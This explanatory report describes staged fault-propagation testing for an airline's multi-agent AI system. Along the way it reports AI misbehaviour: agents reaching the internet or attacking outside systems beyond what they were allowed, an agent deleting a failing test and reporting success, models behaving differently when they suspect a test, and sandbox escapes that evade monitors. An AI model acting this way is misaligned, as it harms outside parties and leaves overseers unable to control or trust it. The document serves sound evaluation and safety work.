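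Unlike many of these models, the airline's agents have no instructions to attack anything, so a test of flight rebooking is less likely to end in a break-in. But it could easily issue real refunds if someone leaves a live password in the test environment.

### OpenAI's containment measures

A second incident showed that detecting a problem is not enough to stop it. On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until employees shut it down roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

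OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. On 18 November it published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safeguards from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the document in detail. A model passes through three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next:

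| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | The internet, staff chat, source code and internal systems | The model's own training to behave as intended, filters that block dangerous use, monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' tasks and systems | The same training and filters, with investigation afterwards |

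In the research stage, three barriers surround the model. A sandbox limits its permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. The teams' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, according to its October publication *Securing our frontier model training environment*. These findings are good evidence that a tester should attack the isolation of a copied environment before trusting it.

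If the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security staff, and a central system called Control Room automatically stops the job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞 explains that it acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it can stop a model even if the researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops too.

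The airline could copy this last feature by giving its agents a permission that expires every minute unless the stop system renews it. However, if the stop system failed, all rebooking would halt, possibly during a storm, so staff need another way to serve passengers.

The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the delay. If an agent takes r wrong actions per minute, the number it can take before it stops is about

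r × (time to the alert + time to the decision + time to stop).

Suppose the payments agent pays 20 wrong refunds a minute, each £36 too high. If the alert came after 12 minutes, as in September, someone responded three minutes later and the agent then took 35 seconds to stop, it would pay about 312 wrong refunds and cost the airline about £11,200. If the agent ran until two and a half hours after the alert, as in September, it would pay 3,240 wrong refunds and cost £116,640. Cutting the 35 seconds to zero would prevent only about 12 wrong refunds, so faster detection matters far more. A cap on total refunds would limit the loss even if nobody noticed the fault.

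Stopping an agent quickly does not help when a single action does the damage. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Halting a model's output also does not cancel requests it has already sent, so the tester must still check the outcome of each unfinished action before restarting the agents.

### Before connecting the agents

The airline should confirm five things before it starts an installation-level test:

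- The agents' credentials work only in the test environment. Someone has tried them on the live systems and seen them fail, and has searched every file the agents can read for other credentials.
- An inventory lists every connection and says whether it is real, simulated or closed. It includes shared services such as package stores and logs, because a missed connection can carry a fault out of the test.
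- The stop command has halted a full-size run, and the tester has timed it from the first wrong action to the last.
- Staff have restored the data from a backup that the agents' credentials cannot delete, and they know how long it took.
- One named person watches the whole run and can abort it without asking anyone.

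## Where agents differ from battery cells

A tester can fix many weaknesses of a fault test by working more carefully, for example by adding runs or planting a more believable fault, but not the weaknesses that come from the differences between agents and battery cells.

### Errors that start in several places at once

Damage in a battery has to spread from cell to cell. Heat and gas reach the nearest cells first, so sensors can track the damage and a wall can stop it. With agents, the same error can appear in several at once without passing between them. If the airline's four agents all run on the same language model, an update that makes the model misread fare classes affects all four. A fault in a shared prompt, memory or login can have the same effect.

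Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause makes several parts fail together. It weakens any safeguard that relies on repeated checks. Suppose three checkers examine every refund, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same wrong refund in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If their misses coincide completely, the figure is 10%, and the second and third checkers add nothing. The table shows some cases in between, assuming that a shared cause makes all three miss and that their other misses are independent:

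| Share of each checker's misses with a shared cause | Wrong refunds that all three miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One-tenth | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.0% |
| All | 10% |

Experiments have found that different language models often make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while those between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

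Models that learn from similar text can pick up the same misconception about Colombian law, but no training text describes this passenger's refund, so the airline's checkers might share fewer errors. They might also share more, if they all accept any reply in the right format.

A common remedy is to use a checker from a different model family. Its benefit was small in an experiment by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the two checkers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss is

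p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The researchers used simple classifiers called linear probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. For two checkers that each miss 10%, the formula gives joint miss rates of 4.2% and 3.3% respectively, compared with 1% for independent checkers. Halving both miss rates within the same family would lower the joint rate to 2.0%, so the airline would gain more from that improvement in accuracy than from using models of different families.

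The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller still. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing accurate models also has a drawback. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. In the example, though, the accurate pair would keep its advantage over the mixed pair until the correlation rose to about 0.65.

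The tester can avoid relying on any of these estimates by giving every checker the same planted fault and counting how often all of them miss it. Multiplying their separate miss rates would assume that the checkers fail independently. The earlier calculation across the four levels does not assume independence because its rates are conditional, so the later rate already includes the effect of any weakness shared by the safeguards on both sides of a boundary.

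In service, nobody knows in advance which refunds are wrong, but a tester can still detect some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately. The airline could ask each checker whether the refund due is more than £60, and then whether it is £60 or less. If two checkers accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it can't distinguish a checker that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one from a checker that is right. Depending on the dataset, the method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

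A common cause can also affect many passengers at once. Suppose the airline handles 1,000 refunds a day and 1% are wrong over the long run. If the errors are independent, about ten refunds are wrong every day. If they come from a fault that affects every refund on one day in a hundred, the average is the same, but the airline sees no errors on 99 days and 1,000 on the other. A test on a single day would probably miss the fault, however many cases it included.

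The tester should therefore list every model, prompt, memory and login that several agents share, and make each one fail for all those agents at once. Batteries also have common causes of failure, such as the rain that entered the enclosure at Elkhorn, and the worst-case start was partly meant to account for them. For agents, the best additional protection is a check that does not use a language model. A rule that compares each refund with the ticket record will not repeat a model's misunderstanding, although it will repeat any error in the record.

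### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which a battery cell cannot do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its latest evidence on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

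The 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered the possibility. It does not show that the model was certain or acted differently. The figure also comes from an alignment evaluation, and a routine flight change may arouse less suspicion.

Ordinary tasks can still look like tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own runs as real use or a test. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the runs from every group of standard tests, including programming and mathematics, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. But its written reasoning during the programming and mathematics tasks never mentioned an alignment evaluation. A model may therefore be able to recognise a test when asked, yet not consider during a task whether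 it is being tested.

Evidence is mixed on whether agents behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true objective or a false one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, which is the reverse of what testers would expect if agents behaved better when watched.

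A small experiment on another model found a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave agents a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The share for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative. They may also be compatible with those of Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

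Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit runs, these readings linked the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a specific choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that this does not show how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

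When a fault is accidental, an agent can't work out the correct fare just by suspecting a test, but the suspicion can affect whether it looks the fare up. Small cues affect how often agents check. In the false-confirmation runs described earlier, far fewer agents re-read the reservation after the researchers removed one cue. An agent that suspects a test might check more than usual and so look safer than it is, or it might check less because it believes the passengers are imaginary.

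Although the 96% finding therefore does not invalidate tests of accidental faults, it is a good reason to doubt that an agent will check as often in deployment as it did in testing. Results that depend on fixed rules in ordinary software do not have this weakness.

Comparing clean and faulty runs removes part of the problem, because both usually look equally artificial. The comparison does not help if the planted fault itself reveals that the run is a test. To check for this, the tester can ask a separate model to label the runs in both sets as real or test, and compare the labels between the sets.

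Searching the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is a weaker check. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can work out this much without writing it down could also suspect a test without mentioning it.

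The best way to keep an agent from recognizing a test is to build the test from real work. Williams and colleagues took past conversations and had a new model write the next reply. When that model was GPT-5.2, it labelled 5.12% of the results as tests, about the same as for real conversations. Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on outside data, so the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' replies. They gave this simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services. A judge model that had to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

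The airline could replay its own past rebookings in this way and change one fare reply. But even a convincing replay can give the wrong rate. In the same study, the researchers used replayed conversations to predict that GPT-5.4 would pass off a calculation as a web search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the replay software and the live service.

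### Records that act weeks later

A battery fire needs fuel, and it spreads only if enough heat reaches the next cell before the first one cools. In the CATL cabinet, the neighbouring cell went into thermal runaway 90 seconds after the heated one. Damaged batteries can reignite days later, but a tester can measure whether one is cooling. By contrast, if an agent enters the wrong flight in a passenger's record, the error can go unread for weeks and then do as much harm as on the first day.

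A short test will miss most of these delayed effects. Suppose the reservations agent saves a wrong note about a passenger, and an agent next reads it after 30 days on average, with the same chance each day. A tester who watches for one week will see the note read in about 21% of runs. To see it read in 95% of runs, the tester would have to watch for about 90 days.

OpenAI recommends that evaluations last as long as runs in real use. This is sensible for an agent that works alone for days, but it does not cover the time between runs. The airline's rebooking agents may finish in ten minutes and leave a note that another agent reads months later.

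The tester can shorten the wait by triggering the later events. In a full copy of the system, staff can move the clock forward and run the nightly finance copy, the monthly points statement and the year-end accounts. They can also have the same passenger book again, so that an agent reads the old notes. This works only for readers the tester knows about. It also uses today's agents, and the airline may have changed the model by the time a real agent reads the note.

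The fifth edition of the battery test lets a run end when the modules have cooled below 60 °C. Under a similar rule for agents, the tester would compare all the stored data with the data from a clean run. The error could still spread from any difference caused by the planted fault. The run could end when someone has corrected each of these differences, or when every component that uses the affected data has read it and the tester has recorded the result. If the tester has to stop earlier, the remaining differences would count as unresolved, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

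Deleting old notes limits how long the tester has to wait to see whether a fault spreads. If the airline erases agents' notes after 30 days, no agent can act on a wrong note after that. But an agent may have drawn conclusions from the note and stored them elsewhere, so the tester has to look for those too.

Even an error that takes effect immediately may go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three mentioned earlier, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company had found those three by searching about 141,000 run records, but the search missed some runs with internet access, including the fourth case, which occurred in January 2026 and which staff found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.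 The airline should likewise keep its complete test records, because a later incident may reveal something nobody had thought to look for.

### Faults that an agent repairs, hides or pursues

A battery cell's response to heat depends on its chemistry, while an agent's response to a fault depends partly on its instructions and goals. In one case, GPT-5 let errors through because it was prompted to trust another agent. An agent may repair a fault, hide it, or do something harmful to get around it.

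Agents sometimes hide their failures, though this is uncommon. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. In one, an agent had to convert a set of software tests. It deleted a test it could not get to work, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then reported that it had converted the tests. If the airline's agents hid failures at the same rate, the tester would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and would have to compare the agent's reports with the outside records to detect it.

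An accidental fault can also lead to deliberate misbehaviour. AISI describes a cybersecurity task that was impossible because someone had set up the test incorrectly. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Impossible tasks also preceded the attack on Hugging Face. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

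The test should also include loud faults because they block the agent, which may then look for a way around them. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, began with a credential that didn't work.

Some harmful behaviour occurs without a fault to trigger it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cybersecurity safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. A tester tracing a planted false value, such as an £84 refund, would not find it in such actions, and could report perfect containment while the agent attacked another company.

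Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. The airline should do the same if an agent uses a forbidden login and says it was only a test.

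A planted fault is a good model of an accident because neither responds to the safeguards. The fare tool returns £84 whether or not anyone checks the refund. An attacker, or an agent pursuing a particular result, can learn from each failure and try something else. Suppose the airline's checks stop a planted wrong refund in 95% of runs. An accident that happens once has a 5% chance of getting through. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, and someone who learns from each failure will probably do better.

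In another AISI experiment on such deliberate attempts, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning, according to 凤凰网. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The pre-release version, with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of all its runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions. Because the models were asked to escape, the experiment does not show how often they would try to during ordinary work.

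Staged testing suits accidental faults such as wrong values, lost replies and false confirmations. If an agent responds to one by evading a restriction or falsifying a record, the tester should stop the run, save the evidence and report the behaviour separately from the rate of spread. Repeating the same fault would show how often it provokes that response, but not what else the agent might try. That requires an adversarial test, in which people or other models look for a way past the safeguards and change their approach after each failure.

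## What the test report must show and when it expires

A test report has to let someone who did not run the test decide whether the agents may go live. At the airline, that person might be the head of customer operations, who will have to answer for any wrong flights and refunds.

### What the report must contain

The reviewer should send the report back if any of these is missing:

- The version of every model, prompt and tool, along with the retry settings and each agent's permissions and spending limits.
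- A map of all connections, marking each one as real, copied, simulated or closed during the test.
- A description of each planted fault, including its exact content, where and how often it occurred, and where the agent could have found the truth.
- Proof that the fault took effect, and the number of runs in which it did not.
- The results of clean runs of the same tasks.
- The number of runs that reached each level and the number in which the fault went further, with an interval for each rate.
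- The silent failures, counted separately from those that raised an alarm.
- The undecided cases, in which the tester stopped before learning the outcome.
- The paths that the tester did not try.

Without the last two, the reviewer cannot tell whether "no spread" means that the error stopped or that nobody looked further. Testers may be tempted to leave them out because they make the work look unfinished.

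### A one-page example

Here is what the airline's report on the false flight confirmation might look like. All the figures are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2, with four agents on one fixed model version; tested 9–20 November 2026 |
| Permissions | Refunds up to £100 without staff approval; no limit on the total |
| Connections | 13 listed: 10 real or copied, 2 simulated (loyalty programme, passengers), 1 closed (creating extra agents) |
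| Planted fault | Booking tool confirms a change it has not made, and does so again on every repeat; the reservation still shows the old flight |
| Fault took effect | 288 of 300 runs; in the other 12, the agent never requested a change |
| Clean runs | 300 runs of the same tasks; 21 went wrong, 3 of them with a wrong flight in the database |
| Call level: agent acted on the false confirmation | 96 of 288 (33%, range 28–39%) |
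| Agent level: agent left the error uncorrected | 60 of 96 (63%, range 53–72%) |
| Workflow level: another agent acted on it | 45 of 60 (75%, range 63–84%) |
| Installation level: loyalty programme recorded the wrong flight | 27 of 45 (60%, range 45–73%) |
| Silent failures | 52 of the 60 uncorrected errors raised no alarm |
| Undecided cases | 6 of the 45 runs ended before the programme had awarded any points |
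| Worst-case start | Payments agent requested £84 instead of £48 in 1,000 cases; the tool paid them all and no alarm went off |
| Untested paths | Notes that agents read on later days; flight changes that take effect after a delay |

The reviewer should first compare the tested system with the one the airline plans to release. If the airline plans to raise the approval threshold to £250 at release, the test's worst-case result understates the possible loss, because a failed agent could request much larger refunds without any employee seeing them.

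The tester was right to exclude the 12 runs in which the fault had no effect from the rates, but the reviewer should ask what those runs had in common. If they were all family bookings, the test provides little evidence about family bookings. The clean runs are less of a concern. Only 1% of them ended with a wrong flight in the database, so ordinary failures can explain few of the 60 uncorrected errors.

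The installation rate is the least reliable of the four. The airline wrote the simulated loyalty programme, so the 60% partly reflects its own assumptions about the partner's software. The six undecided cases could raise the figure to 33 of 45, or 73%. A careful reviewer would therefore rely on the workflow result, where another agent acted on the error in 45 of the 288 runs with the fault, or about 16%.

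Whether 16% is acceptable depends on how often the fault occurs. Suppose the airline makes 100,000 flight changes a year and finds in its records one false confirmation per 1,000 changes. That is 100 false confirmations a year, and about 16 of them would lead another agent to act on the wrong flight. Most of those 16 would probably raise no alarm, so the airline might learn of them only when a passenger arrives on the wrong day.

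The reviewer can accept the test as sound and still refuse the release. Here, the reviewer might ask for a limit on total refunds and a rule that the messages agent must read the reservation before writing to a passenger. The tester could test the rule on the 60 saved records. The agents' ability to create extra agents would have to stay off, because nobody has tested it.

### How battery data reach a decision

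Battery reviewers also judge test results against a particular site. The 2023 edition of NFPA 855, a US standard for installing stationary batteries, normally limits indoor batteries to groups of 50 kilowatt-hours, spaced at least three feet (0.9 metres) from one another and from the walls. The local authority, often the fire department, can approve larger groups or smaller gaps based on fire tests.

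The CATL cabinet described earlier holds about 370 kilowatt-hours, so a site designer who wants to use it must present such evidence. The designer submits the test report with drawings of the site, and the authority checks whether the two match. In the test, neighbouring cabinets stayed cool at one spacing, which does not justify placing cabinets closer together. The same report could therefore support approval at one site and rejection at another.

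An agent test likewise supports a decision about one installation. A second airline might buy the same four agents but connect them to a booking system that keeps no readable record of each reservation. Its agents would have no record to check a false confirmation against, so the rates measured at the first airline would not apply.

The fire authority represents people who did not choose the battery but would suffer from a fire. The airline's agents can also harm outsiders, such as the company that runs the loyalty programme. That company should see the installation-level results and have a say in how far faults may spread into its records.

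### From a test report to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on such arguments. The airline's safety case might claim that false confirmations will mislead no more than five passengers a year. To support that claim, the airline would need evidence of how often the booking tool gives a false confirmation, how often the error spreads and how many flight changes the agents will handle.

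The fault test supplies only the second of these. If the booking tool gives ten times as many false confirmations during a storm, the claim can be false even though the test was correct. A safety case makes such a gap easier to find because the airline has to state every step of the argument. The airline must also state what the agent will be used for, so a case for rebooking single passengers would not cover tour groups.

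In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from trial and feedback. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

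According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence in a safety review is insufficient. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

The airline cannot use a model developer's safety case in place of its own. OpenAI can present evidence about how its model behaves, but it does not know which systems read the airline's database. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that, at AI companies, many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

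### Who should judge

Although the developers know the system best, they also want to release it. An outside assessor has less reason to overlook a bad result, but can examine only what the developers allow. In late 2026, two AI companies began placing outside assessors in their offices, and the terms of those arrangements show what an assessor needs to negotiate. These assessments are broader than a fault test because they concern the companies' own models and safety practices.

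Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun work at the company. It says evaluators need expertise and must be independent, which means they cannot hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involved four organisations. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details.

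| Assessor | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto; it can require redactions in preset categories and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to undermine control | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
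| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations; OpenAI decides on any further access | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets priorities within the agreed access | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

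Apollo Research cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Critics object that assessors have less than the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She says such conversations help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

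Even when an assessor has good access, outsiders may not be able to check its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

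When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, but said the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. This objection applies more strongly to a general verdict on a model's safety than to a staged fault test, which supports a narrow claim about a known error. But testers still have to use judgement in choosing the faults, so a reviewer needs to see the evidence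 as well as the verdict.

The airline could hire an assessor who had no part in building the agents and agree on a few terms in advance. The assessor would choose some of the planted faults without telling the developers, read the complete traces and check that the tested version is the one going live. The CATL report lacked this last check, because UL had not confirmed that its sample matched the factory's products. The assessor should also list every request the airline refused. Transluce plans to do this, and its full findings will go to the board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. The airline's assessor likewise needs to report to someone who can stop the release.

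The evaluator's expertise also matters. In the EconoTimes article, Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, warns that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

### What existing guidance asks for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists cascading failures as ASI08 in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* for 2026. The entry covers how a fault spreads and grows across agents, whatever its origin. Its recommendations include isolating agents from one another, limiting how fast they can act, and adding automatic cut-offs between the agent that plans and those that carry out the plan.

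One recommendation in the entry comes close to a propagation test: developers should replay recorded agent actions in an isolated copy of the live system, and widen what the agents may do only if the damage stays within preset limits. However, a replay contains only the faults that were in the recording. The entry does not recommend planting a known error and measuring how often it crosses each boundary.

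Official guidance published in 2026 is also advisory. The NSA warns developers about repeated requests in its document on the Model Context Protocol, and Reid and colleagues recommend testing all the agents together in their report for the Australian government. A buyer who wants measured rates of spread should therefore require them in the contract.

### When the result expires

A result applies to the system that the tester tested. After a change, the tester should begin at the lowest level that the change can affect:

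| What changed | Where to start | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Call level, for every agent that uses it | Clean runs, then errors that several agents share |
| Prompt | Call level, for the agent with the new prompt | Whether it still looks up the facts before acting |
| Tool | Call level, for every agent that uses it | New kinds of false reply, and whether repeating a request is safe |
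| Permission | Agent level, plus the worst-case start | What the agent does with the new power, or when the system refuses a request |
| Topology | Workflow level | Which agents now receive the error, and from how many sources |
| Connected system | Installation level, or call level if agents read its replies | Whether it accepts a wrong entry |

The tester then has to work upwards, because each rate depends on the states the level below produced. Suppose a new prompt makes the reservations agent write "change confirmed and checked" after every reply. The coordinating agent has not changed, but it may now trust a false confirmation more often. The tester can stop at the level where the records, messages and notes match those from the earlier test, apart from ordinary variation.

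Changes higher up take less work to retest. If the airline only adds a connection between two agents, the reservations agent still produces the same wrong records, so the workflow test can start from the saved records.

Small changes happen too often to run the full test each time. The airline could keep a regression set, a fixed group of cases that it reruns after every change. The set should include the silent faults that spread furthest, a few loud ones, the three kinds of interrupted action and some clean runs. Stored tool replies keep the cost down. If a reworded email template changes none of the results, the airline can probably release it. A new model or a wider permission needs the full procedure even if every regression case passes.

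A small set of runs reliably catches only large changes. Suppose a safeguard stopped a fault in every earlier run, and an update now lets it through 10% of the time. Thirty independent runs have a 96% chance of revealing this. If the new rate is 2%, the chance is only 45%. The airline should therefore compare each version with the last fully tested one, not with the previous version. Otherwise, five updates that each add two percentage points to the failure rate could pass unnoticed and together add ten.

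Developers may also fix the cases in the set and leave similar ones broken. The assessor can guard against this by keeping some cases secret and replacing a few each month.

The system can change without a new release, because a model provider may update a model under the same name and the agents' shared memory grows with every case. The airline should ask for a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and run the regression set every week even if its developers have changed nothing.

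The report should also carry a date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents in use inside four AI companies, gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March. The airline could have its report expire after six months, or sooner if a real incident involves a fault or connection that the test left out.
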